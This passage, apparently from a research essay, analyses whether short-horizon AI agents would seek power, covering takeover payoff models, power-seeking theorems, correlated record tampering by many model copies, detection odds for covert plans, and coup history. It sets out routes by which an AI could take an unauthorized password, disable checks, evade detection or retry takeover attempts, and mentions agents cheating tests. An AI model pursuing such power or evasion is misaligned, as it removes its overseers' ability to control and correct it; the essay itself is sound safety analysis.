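| How far ahead the agent cares | Chance of success needed for the six-month attempt to pay |
|---|---|
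| 6 months or less | No chance is high enough |
| 7 months | 40% |
| 9 months | 20% |
| 12 months | 15% |
| 24 months | 11.7% |
| 120 months | 10.3% |

The horizon matters a lot when it is close to the length of the attempt and very little once it is several times longer. Extending it from one year to ten lowers the chance of success needed for seizing power to pay only from 15% to 10.3%. So an agent that already cares about the next few years is held back mainly by a low chance of success, and anyone who expects it not to seize power has to argue that it lacks the ability.

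However large the prize U is, H must still exceed T. The prize also depends on what the agent wants. An agent that passes its tests 90% of the time and wants only to pass them has little to gain, because power could raise its pass rate to 100% at most. With b at 0.9 and U at 1, a takeover would need more than a 90% chance of success, however far ahead the agent cared. Tarsney similarly says that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

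The required horizon also depends on what happens after a failure. If nobody noticed a failed attempt and the agent kept its job, the condition would become H > T(1 + fb/(p(U − b))). At an 11% chance of success, the required horizon would fall from 36 months to about 9. Even at a 1% chance, a 40-month horizon would be enough. Carlsmith likewise argues that when success is far from certain, it matters a lot how bad failure would be for the AI.

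Suppose instead that the agent has no cutoff but gives each month a fraction γ of the weight of the month before. It then gains from the attempt when γ^T is greater than fb/(pU − b + fb). With the numbers above, γ must exceed about 0.76 when the chance of success is 30% and about 0.97 when it is 11%. An agent with γ = 0.77 gives the whole future about as much weight as a little over four full months, but at a 30% chance it would still gain from a six-month attempt. A deadline is therefore a stronger protection than gradual discounting, because an agent that gives little weight to the seventh month and later can still gain when the prize is ten times its normal earnings.

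The model leaves out one of Carlsmith's factors, how much the AI dislikes the steps toward power, such as lying or harming people. A strong enough aversion would stop an attempt that the inequality favors. Carlsmith expects aversion to help more against an AI with only a few routes to power, because an AI with many can look for one that avoids whatever it dislikes.

### What the theorems assume about time

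Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to seek power in environments with certain symmetries, a narrower claim than the title suggests. In these environments, one choice makes available a copy of everything another choice does, and often more. They used a Markov decision process, a standard reinforcement learning model with a set of states, actions that move an agent between them and a reward for each state. The discount rate γ is again between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a more patient agent.

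They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. For a state s, they take the best total reward an agent could get from there, average it over many possible reward functions, and adjust it:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

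In their main example, as Thorstad describes it, an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown leaves the agent in one state forever, so its power there is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The room on the left also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them for two steps in a row. For a very impatient agent, the power of the left room is still close to 2/3. As the agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1, that power falls to about 0.58. The power an option gives therefore depends partly on how far ahead the agent looks.

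The proof counts reward functions. If an agent's rewards make shutdown the best choice, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state in one of the rooms makes it prefer the room. The rooms contain more states, so these swaps produce at least as many reward functions that favor staying on as there are that favor shutting down. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favor keeping options open.

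Turner and colleagues make three claims about power-seeking, and these depend on patience to different degrees.

| Claim | Discount rate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most reward functions favor keeping options open | Any value from 0 to 1 | Needs symmetries that few environments have |
| Most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown | Exactly 1, so that only average reward over the long run counts | Applies more widely, but only to agents with no impatience at all |
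| Optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense | Close to 1 | A conjecture without a proof |

The claim about keeping options open covers impatient agents, but it doesn't answer the planning objection. At γ = 0, the agent takes whichever next state has the highest reward, so if every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, it is equally likely to go left or right. More patient agents can have a real tendency to keep their options open, but in the example the agent enters the larger room in one step and gives up nothing to do so. In the simple model, that corresponds to a T of one step and an f of zero, while the objection is about cases where seizing power takes longer and the agent has to give something up.

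The claim about shutdown assumes an unlimited horizon. When only the long-run average counts, temporary losses don't matter, so an attempt in the simple model would be worthwhile whenever pU exceeded b. Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, such an agent avoids immediate death because it can reach far more states by staying alive.

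Even for perfectly patient agents, more power isn't always better. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. They also caution that real agents see only part of their environment and are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

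Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimal behavior in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing one of its settings can change its choice from one outcome to another. They show that most settings of a retargetable procedure lead to an outcome in the larger set, which usually means that the agent has stayed alive with its options open. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that highly retargetable training methods may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. Dropping the optimality assumption makes the theory more relevant to trained systems, which are never perfectly optimal, but the theory doesn't predict how far ahead those systems will care about outcomes.

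Tarsney noticed that the earlier theorems depend on discounted rewards and replaced them with a more general framework, in which an agent makes choices in a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. His framework doesn't account for time, so an agent loses nothing by taking a slower path to the same outcome. He leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. The simple model above is a crude attempt to answer that question for one agent with known goals. Tarsney asks for the probability across all the goals an AI might have, which is much harder to calculate.

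### Thorstad's case against the theorems

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that power-seeking theorems can't support the conclusion people draw from them, that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. One of its targets is an early model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which a superintelligent agent divides resources among the regions of a universe over a fixed number of steps, without discounting the future. The agent takes resources from regions it cares less about and spends them on regions it cares more about, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that it would not leave humans' region alone.

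Thorstad finds this result unsurprising, since everyone knows that an agent that doesn't care about humans would treat them badly. The result depends on how much weight the agent gives the human region, which the agent's designers choose. If they made that weight large, the agent would send resources to humans under the same theorem.

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown but need one about taking over. An agent trying to take over would resist being switched off, but that doesn't show that agents will try to take over. A preference for keeping options open doesn't lead directly to that conclusion either. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for example by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

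Thorstad then supposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can count sheep there in many ways, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most agents will choose to enter it. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then designers could easily remove the danger by adding Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

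Thorstad also argues that comparing swapped reward functions ignores how a real agent came to have its values. Given a choice between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her, he would help. If the values he puts on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most of the possible rearrangements favor a crime, but it would not make him any more likely to commit one. Training and learning shape an AI's values, so counting the bad rearrangements is a poor way to estimate how likely they are.

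I find Thorstad persuasive about the theorems and less so about AI systems. We can't infer what a trained agent will want from the counting argument. But he supports his claim that advanced AI would understand morality better than the theorems assume partly by citing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which refused in conversation to give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. That refusal is weak evidence about how an agent rewarded for results would act, as the agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show.

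His argument also applies to patience, though he doesn't pursue this point. The theorems rearrange which states an agent values but keep its discount rate fixed. Even if most of the resulting agents with γ close to 1 sought power, the proofs would give no reason to expect γ to be close to 1. That depends on training, and on whether developers who want an agent to care only about the short term can produce one.

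### Routes to power without a long plan

Several replies to the objection do not assume that a takeover needs a long plan. One is that a very capable AI could take over quickly. The required horizon is proportional to T, the length of the attempt. At a 30% chance of success, the horizon only has to be 1.25 times as long as the attempt, so a one-day takeover would be worthwhile for an agent that cared about the next thirty hours.

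The reply refutes the objection for an agent that could do this, because short-term concern no longer protects anyone. But the reply assumes a lot. The agent would have about six hours to enjoy its power, so it would need a goal that power could serve almost immediately. Some steps would also have to wait for other people or physical processes. Carlsmith observes that the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that some AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. If that is even somewhat wrong, the AI faces real trade-offs.

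The objection still holds for weaker, earlier systems. Carlsmith thinks these could be extremely useful for alignment research, cybersecurity and perhaps coordination between people, all of which would help with the more powerful systems that follow. If he is right, a period in which AI is useful but can't take over quickly would be valuable even if it didn't last.

Many agents with short horizons could also undermine human control together, without any of them planning to. The tampering that Christiano described benefits an agent within the hour, and copies of one model are likely to share the same tendencies. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which tampers with its records in 1% of hours. If they act independently, about ten are tampering at any time, and the others can help catch them. If they all respond to the same trigger, no agent tampers in 99% of hours, and in the other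 1% they all do, including the ones that check the others. Agents that start later would find the checks already disabled and would have the same short-term reason to leave them that way.

This shows that agents aren't necessarily safe together just because each has a short horizon, but it doesn't show that a takeover would follow. People might still be able to shut everything down, and agents that care only about the current hour have no reason to prepare for a shutdown. The reply is incomplete without evidence that many failures would happen together and that people couldn't recover from them. Carlsmith also mentions a stranger possibility, in which a short-horizon AI helps another AI take over because it suspects that it is in a simulation and will soon get a reward for helping. He considers this far from the central case.

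*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI seeks it. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces human labor and judgment, that dependence weakens, and so do explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes could reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, until people can no longer regain their influence.

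No single step on this route requires a long-range plan. The planning objection's first premise is that most paid work comes in short, checkable pieces, but that makes this route easier, because people will hand over such work most readily. A company could check every piece and still lose the employees who understood how the pieces fit together.

The gradual disempowerment argument does not answer the objection, which is about whether capable AI systems will seek power. Kulveit and colleagues can agree that they won't. Their argument matters to anyone who takes the objection as a reason to stop worrying about losing control. One critic of Carlsmith's framework thought that if AI systems lawfully outcompeted people and ended up with almost all the wealth, this would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself.

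Finally, an agent may have good reasons to seek a little power for a short time. Suppose an agent has a day's programming to do and could work 50% faster with an administrator's password it isn't authorized to use. Trying to get the password would take a quarter of an hour, during which the agent would do no other work, and would succeed 90% of the time. Measured in hours, the inequality has b = 1, U = 1.5, f = 1, T = 0.25 and p = 0.9. If failure ended the job, the attempt would still increase the agent's expected output when it had more than about an hour of work left. If failure only produced an error message, a 50% chance of success would be enough with more than an hour and a quarter left.

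Avoiding shutdown can benefit an agent just as quickly, since the coffee-fetching AI needs to keep running for its five minutes. Developers can punish the attempts they see, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this may reward power-seeking that is more discreet or happens where monitoring is weak.

This reply refutes the last step of the objection as it stands, from "no plan for a takeover" to "no likely power-seeking," but not the earlier steps about takeover. An agent that takes a password to finish its work by five o'clock has no reason to keep it afterward. Carlsmith thinks a takeover might begin with AI systems that want only somewhat more freedom or resources, but he expects that at some point they would have to aim at takeover directly. Then how long the attempt would take and how far ahead they care would matter again.

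## How errors and detection add up over a long plan

An agent that would gain from seizing power still has to carry the attempt through, and a long plan has more places to go wrong than a short one. Suppose each step carries a probability e of a mistake that ends the plan. If the agent can't repair any of these mistakes, its chance of finishing n steps is

(1 − e)^n.

This is the formula behind Barak and Edelman's point about late rewards. The formula applies equally to an agent doing a job after training, where it seems to favor the planning objection, because a plan to take over a country would surely have a great many steps.

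### Mistakes that an agent can repair

Most mistakes don't end a plan immediately. If the agent, or some check on its work, catches and repairs a share r of them, the chance of a fatal mistake at each step falls from e to e(1 − r). The table shows the effect when e is 1%.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Fatal mistakes per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
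|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Tests and saved copies allow a high r in software work. After a mistake, the agent loses time but keeps the project, so a chain of thousands of edits can succeed even if many of them fail. Most of the mistakes that remain are ones no test covers.

Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, compares the buildup of errors in AI agents to cancer in animals. Large mammals have many more cells than small ones and live longer, so if they had the same cancer risk per cell, they would die before reaching maturity. They probably survive because they evolved better ways to correct errors, although biologists still debate the explanation. Hamilton suggests that AI agents may need to suppress their errors in a similar way to work reliably on very long tasks.

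### Ord's half-life model

Nobody can count the steps in most real tasks, but METR has recorded how success falls as task length grows. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule to explain the pattern. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of task length. Its chance of success at task length t is then

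2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50% time horizon. Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The rule would hold if a long task were a series of short ones and the agent had to succeed at all of them without repairing earlier failures. It also gives the horizon for any other success rate s as h × ln(s)/ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32h and the 99% horizon about h/69. Horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, and at that pace the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

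The model did reasonably well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI system from the company Anthropic and the best that METR had tested at the time. It did much worse on two later Anthropic systems.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon reported by METR | Reported ratio of 80% to 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
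| Claude Opus 4.5 (older set of tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (newer set, February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

These figures are rough. When METR (2026) announced its newer set of tasks, it said that on the older set, the upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5 had been 4.4 times the estimate. It had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In March 2026, METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives the later figure for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. If the 80% figure had stayed the same, the ratio would be about 0.09, still far below 0.32.

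OpenAI's figures for its own research work depart from the half-life rule in the same direction. According to iXBT's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Doubling a task's length should square the chance of success, so the rule predicts about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents complete 35%. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the comparison is rough.

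### What the misfit means

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton had fitted a slightly more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/h)^c). This is the half-life model when c is 1, but when c is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found c below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans attempting the same kind of tasks.

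| Task length | Success if c = 1 | Success if c = 0.6 | Success if c = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h/69 | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 0.32h | 80% | 70% | 63% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4h | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10h | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

An agent with a c of 0.6 does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. Its 99% horizon would be around 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon. For an agent with the 50% horizon that Opus 4.5 had on the older tasks, that is 15 seconds, compared with about four minutes under the half-life model. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's c for Opus 4.5 was close to the other models', because Opus 4.5's low 80% horizon should have made its c look more like a human's. He suspected that noise was the cause.

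He also warned that the 99% horizon is very uncertain. The curve Hamilton used and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's predicts a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks and very short ones. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50% threshold does not address reliability at all. The objection has some force for a takeover plan, which might need thousands of steps to go right, but it applies equally to paid work that can't tolerate mistakes.

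The falling failure rate could mean that agents which get through the early part of a task have found a good approach and rarely fail later. But tasks also differ in difficulty, and this alone could produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its 50% horizon is then about 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon about 38 minutes, roughly a quarter as long, even though its failure rate never changes during any task. This happens because most of its failures at short lengths are on the hard tasks, while most of its successes at long lengths are on the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

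*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't separate the two explanations when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for all three Claude models above. The paper instead uses repeated attempts to tell them apart. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two successes on a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one success on a two-hour task, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If two successes are more likely, the failure rate rises as a task goes on.

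Zhao found signs of a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and the signs disappeared for all ten of the strongest models on tasks with measured times. His test assumes, among other things, that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. The rising rate might also mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

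The half-life model's poor fit shows that a constant error rate derived from a 50% time horizon can't reliably predict success at a plan a hundred times longer. The poor fit is not evidence that AI agents have learned to recover from mistakes.

### Plans that have to stay secret

A covert plan can also fail by exposure, which no saved copy can undo and which the agent's opponents are trying to bring about. If each step has a probability d of exposing the plan, the chance of finishing n steps becomes

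[(1 − e(1 − r)) × (1 − d)]^n.

An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and repairs 99% of them completes 1,000 ordinary steps 90% of the time. A 0.1% chance of exposure at each step reduces this to 33%, and a 1% chance reduces it to about 0.004%. At a 0.1% chance of exposure, repairing every ordinary mistake would raise the success rate only from 33% to 37%.

The calculation underestimates the agent's chance of success if most steps look innocent. Registering a company or renting a server doesn't expose the agent by itself. If only 10 of the 1,000 steps carry a 1% risk of exposure and the rest carry none, the agent still finishes 82% of the time. People who find something odd may also mistake it for a software fault, which gives the agent another chance.

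But the calculation is too optimistic, because investigators can still find payment records and server logs after a step is over. Suppose that an agent does one incriminating thing each week, leaving a trace that investigators have a 0.1% chance of finding in that week and in each later week. The chance that they have found nothing is about 25% after one year and 0.4% after two. If the agent did all 52 of the first year's acts in a single week and seized power at the end of it, its chance of going undetected would be 95%.

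The risk of detection depends on elapsed time as well as task length, so every wait for an outside event adds to it. An agent can lower the risk from a trace by deleting it, though the deletion may leave another trace.

All these probabilities are invented, and METR's data offer little to replace them with. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, which says that none involves other autonomous agents and very few penalize mistakes. Measured horizons therefore come mainly from work that nobody is trying to stop, and an agent's horizon would probably be shorter on covert work against opponents.

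### Many copies and many attempts

A low chance of success matters less to an agent that can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q is 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts give more than 99%. No human conspirator gets 500 attempts, but a company may run thousands of copies of one AI model, so repeated attempts look like a strong reply to the objection.

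The formula assumes that attempts fail independently, but copies of a model share weaknesses. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gets mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. Because the agent always fails at a third of them, it can succeed on at most about 67%, however many attempts it makes. Zhao cites a similar finding across METR's data. Repeated attempts at a task all end the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

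For a takeover plan, the average chance of success may therefore be a poor guide to how much trying again would help. If a model misunderstands how banks check large transfers, every copy's plan will fail at the bank. But agents can vary their approach or learn from earlier failures, so later attempts may do better than the formula predicts.

The other assumption is that defenders don't respond to failed attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, gets caught with probability x and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the operators shut down every copy of the model the first time they catch an attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is at most q/(q + x). With a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of being caught, that limit is about 9%, however many copies there are.

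A weaker response also limits the benefit of trying again. If defenders halve the chance of success after every failure, starting from 1%, even an endless series of attempts has only about a 2% chance of success. Launching all the attempts at once would give defenders no time to learn from the first, but it would also create many simultaneous chances of exposure, and the successful copy would still have to win before people reacted to the ones that failed.

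The formula works best for small unauthorized acts, such as guessing a password, where failure has almost no consequences. Many login systems therefore lock an account after a few wrong guesses, which turns a recoverable error into one that alerts a defender.

### Whether failures are random or consistent

Trying again helps an agent whose failures are random but not one that makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program and several universities, measured how much of AI models' error is of each kind. They divide a model's error on a question into bias and variance:

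error = bias² + variance.

A model's errors are all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and include variance if its answers scatter. In the study, "error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance, from 0 to 1. The question is whether future AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, as in stories about takeover, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

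Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

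Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. When they split the answers at the median length, the longer half was substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. This suggests that length contributes to incoherence apart from difficulty, although a model may also write more because its reasoning has become incoherent.

The results for larger models were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the bigger ones made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In an artificial test, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point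 of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to follow the steps toward it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This supports the planning objection, because a takeover requires keeping the same purpose across a great many actions. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while an agent becomes more dependable. Suppose an old model's error on some set of tasks is 40 units, half from bias and half from variance, and a new model's is 10 units, of which 8 come from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the error from variance falls from 20 units to 8, so the new model would follow a long plan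 better.

The tests also leave out the case that worries people most, in which training rewards something other than what the designers wanted. The study measures bias against a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved little of this mismatch. Where it exists, they expect it to dominate errors as models become more capable. Someone who fears agents that learned to cheat their tests, as those in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments did, can accept every result in the study and still expect consistent misbehavior.

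Averaging can also reduce random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. They point out that this is impractical for a series of actions in the world, which an agent usually can't undo and repeat. An agent could still ask 32 copies of itself which action to take and then act once. That would remove much of the randomness from its choices, but not a mistake that all 32 copies share.

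## What human work and human seizures of power show about planning

Social scientists have measured a little about both human work and seizures of power. Records of jobs bear on the objection's first premise, that most paid work comes in short pieces that someone can check. Records of coups, conquests and frauds bear on the second, that taking power needs longer plans with less room for mistakes.

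### How long a worker goes unchecked

In the 1950s, the social scientist Elliott Jaques was a consultant to Glacier Metal, a British manufacturer, and wanted a way to compare jobs as different as machine operator and managing director. He compared them by their "time-span of discretion", which the Global Organization Design Society, a group that promotes his ideas, defines as the length of the longest task a manager assigns to a role. The manager trusts the employee to work without further supervision for that long. *Why Time Span of Discretion Works* (Christian, 2013) describes it as the time before someone's decisions come due.

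Jaques got his figures mainly from managers. He asked what assignments they had given and when each had to be finished, and the longest assignment set the role's time-span. Xray Delta's *Elliot Jaques’ Concept of Time-Horizon*, a consultant's blog post, gives the example of a role whose holder must set up the suppliers for a new aircraft within two years. The role's time-span is 24 months, even if no single step takes more than an afternoon. Time-span therefore measures elapsed time and is a poor guide to task length as METR measures it.

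Jaques claimed that real layers of management begin at the same time-spans in every organization. *Hierarchical Layering* gives the boundaries, and *Role Complexity and Task Complexity* places shop-floor and office work in the lowest layer.

| Layer | Longest assignment | Typical role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day to three months | Shop-floor or office worker |
| 2 | Three months to one year | First-line manager |
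| 3 | One to two years | Head of a department |
| 4 | Two to five years | General manager |
| 5 | Five to ten years | Head of a large business |
| 6 | Ten to twenty years | Executive over a group of businesses |
| 7 | Twenty years or more | Chief executive of a very large corporation |

The method has obvious weaknesses. Managers choose the deadlines, and the longest assignment may be a tiny part of the job. Christian, who defends the method, writes that time-span draws more complaints than anything else in Jaques's work, even from people who follow the rest. Much of the favorable evidence comes from Jaques and his associates, whom the magazine strategy+business portrayed as a small, loyal circle. Jaques's main argument that the measure captured something real was that people in jobs with equal time-spans named similar amounts as fair pay.

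Time-span also fails to distinguish slow work from hard work. A forester whose employer wants a mature stand of oaks in twenty years would rank beside the chief executive of a very large corporation. Measuring only to the next review would cut the forester's time-span to a year if someone inspects the trees every spring, but it would also cut the chief executive's to a few months, because chief executives report to a board several times a year.

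### How much work is short

The shape of a hierarchy gives a rough idea of how many jobs fall into each of Jaques's layers. A company with all seven layers, where every manager has five direct subordinates, would employ 19,531 people, with 80% in the bottom layer and 16% in the layer above. If pay doubled with each layer up, the bottom layer would earn 60% of the total and the bottom two would earn 84%.

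These numbers are invented, but any hierarchy in which managers supervise several people gives a similar pattern. In such a hierarchy, people whose longest assignment lasts less than a year do most of the paid work, counted by jobs or by wages, which supports the first premise. Even a general manager's two-year project consists mostly of meetings, documents and decisions that take hours or days.

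The remaining 16% of pay is still a lot of money for an AI developer to pass up, and it goes to the people who decide what everyone else's short tasks should be. Jaques thought that only some people could handle the longest assignments. The Swedish finding that chief executives' test scores rise with firm size fits his view, though the way boards choose chief executives could also explain that finding. An AI company that wanted to sell the whole organization, as Carlsmith expects, would need systems that could do the work of the upper layers too.

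### Half of all coups succeed

Coups are the best-documented kind of power seizure. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They merged 14 earlier datasets, checked the events against news archives, and were left with 457 attempts in 94 countries. Of these, 227 (49.7%) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days.

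A success rate of one in two is surprisingly high for something so dangerous, and the officers' rank explains much of it. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) found that officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defense ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4% of their coup attempts, compared with 29% for all other officers.

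In *Seizing power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh used 300 hours of interviews and a dataset of 471 coup attempts to explain such differences. He argued that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what they expect the others to do, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side. An officer who hears at dawn that soldiers have taken the radio station has little time to judge either side's merits. If he joins the losing side, he may go to prison or lose his men in a pointless fight, so he tries to guess which side the other officers will join.

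Singh argues that plotters win by making their victory look certain. Singh calls this "making a fact," which the magazine Australian Outlook summarizes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the plotters. A general can do this more easily than a captain because other commanders take his calls and believe him. The theory also explains why plotters head for broadcasting stations and why coups usually involve little bloodshed.

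The Soviet coup of August 1991 is Singh's hardest case, because the plotters had the military's leaders behind them and still lost. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts how Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters had little support and that troops were leaving them. The plotters began to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

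Orbach accepts much of the theory but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. He notes that Singh's sample starts in 1950 and that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some generals leaned toward supporting them until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered it to put down the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz argues that plotters may get their message believed only because the government has already lost its legitimacy, which would make the message less important than Singh thinks.

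These disagreements matter less to the planning objection than what all three writers accept. The visible part of a coup takes hours or days, and its outcome depends on how other people react. A detailed plan helps until the first broadcast, after which the plotters need speed, nerve and a reputation. So the second premise is wrong if it means that the seizure itself must be a long project, but it is right about opposition and right that small mistakes can be ruinous.

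### How long plotters prepared, and how often someone found out

Coup datasets generally record the date of the attempt, not of the first secret meeting, so evidence about preparation comes mainly from individual cases. Allies of the officers who tried to kill Hitler on July 20, 1944, were planning to remove him as early as 1938. In March 1943, members of the group put a bomb on his plane, but it failed to go off. The secret police arrested several members before the July attempt without uncovering the plan. In Egypt, Gamal Abdel Nasser's Free Officers organized for about three years before they took power in July 1952, and they acted earlier than planned when they heard that arrests were coming.

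Other attempts took far less time. Jerry Rawlings, a young air force officer in Ghana, led a mutiny in May 1979. It failed within hours, and he went on trial for his life. Soldiers freed him on June 4, and he was running the country by that evening. His case also shows that plotters can still gain power after being exposed. Hugo Chávez went to prison for his failed 1992 coup in Venezuela and was elected president in 1998.

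Some datasets also include plots that never became attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers the world from 1945 to early 2026, and McGowan's *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003) covers sub-Saharan Africa.

| | Took power | Tried and failed | Plots with no attempt | Success rate of attempts | Success rate if plots count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | Left out | 50% | Not available |
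| Cline Center, 1945–2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 54% | 41% |
| McGowan, 1956–2001 | 80 | 108 | 139 | 43% | 24% |

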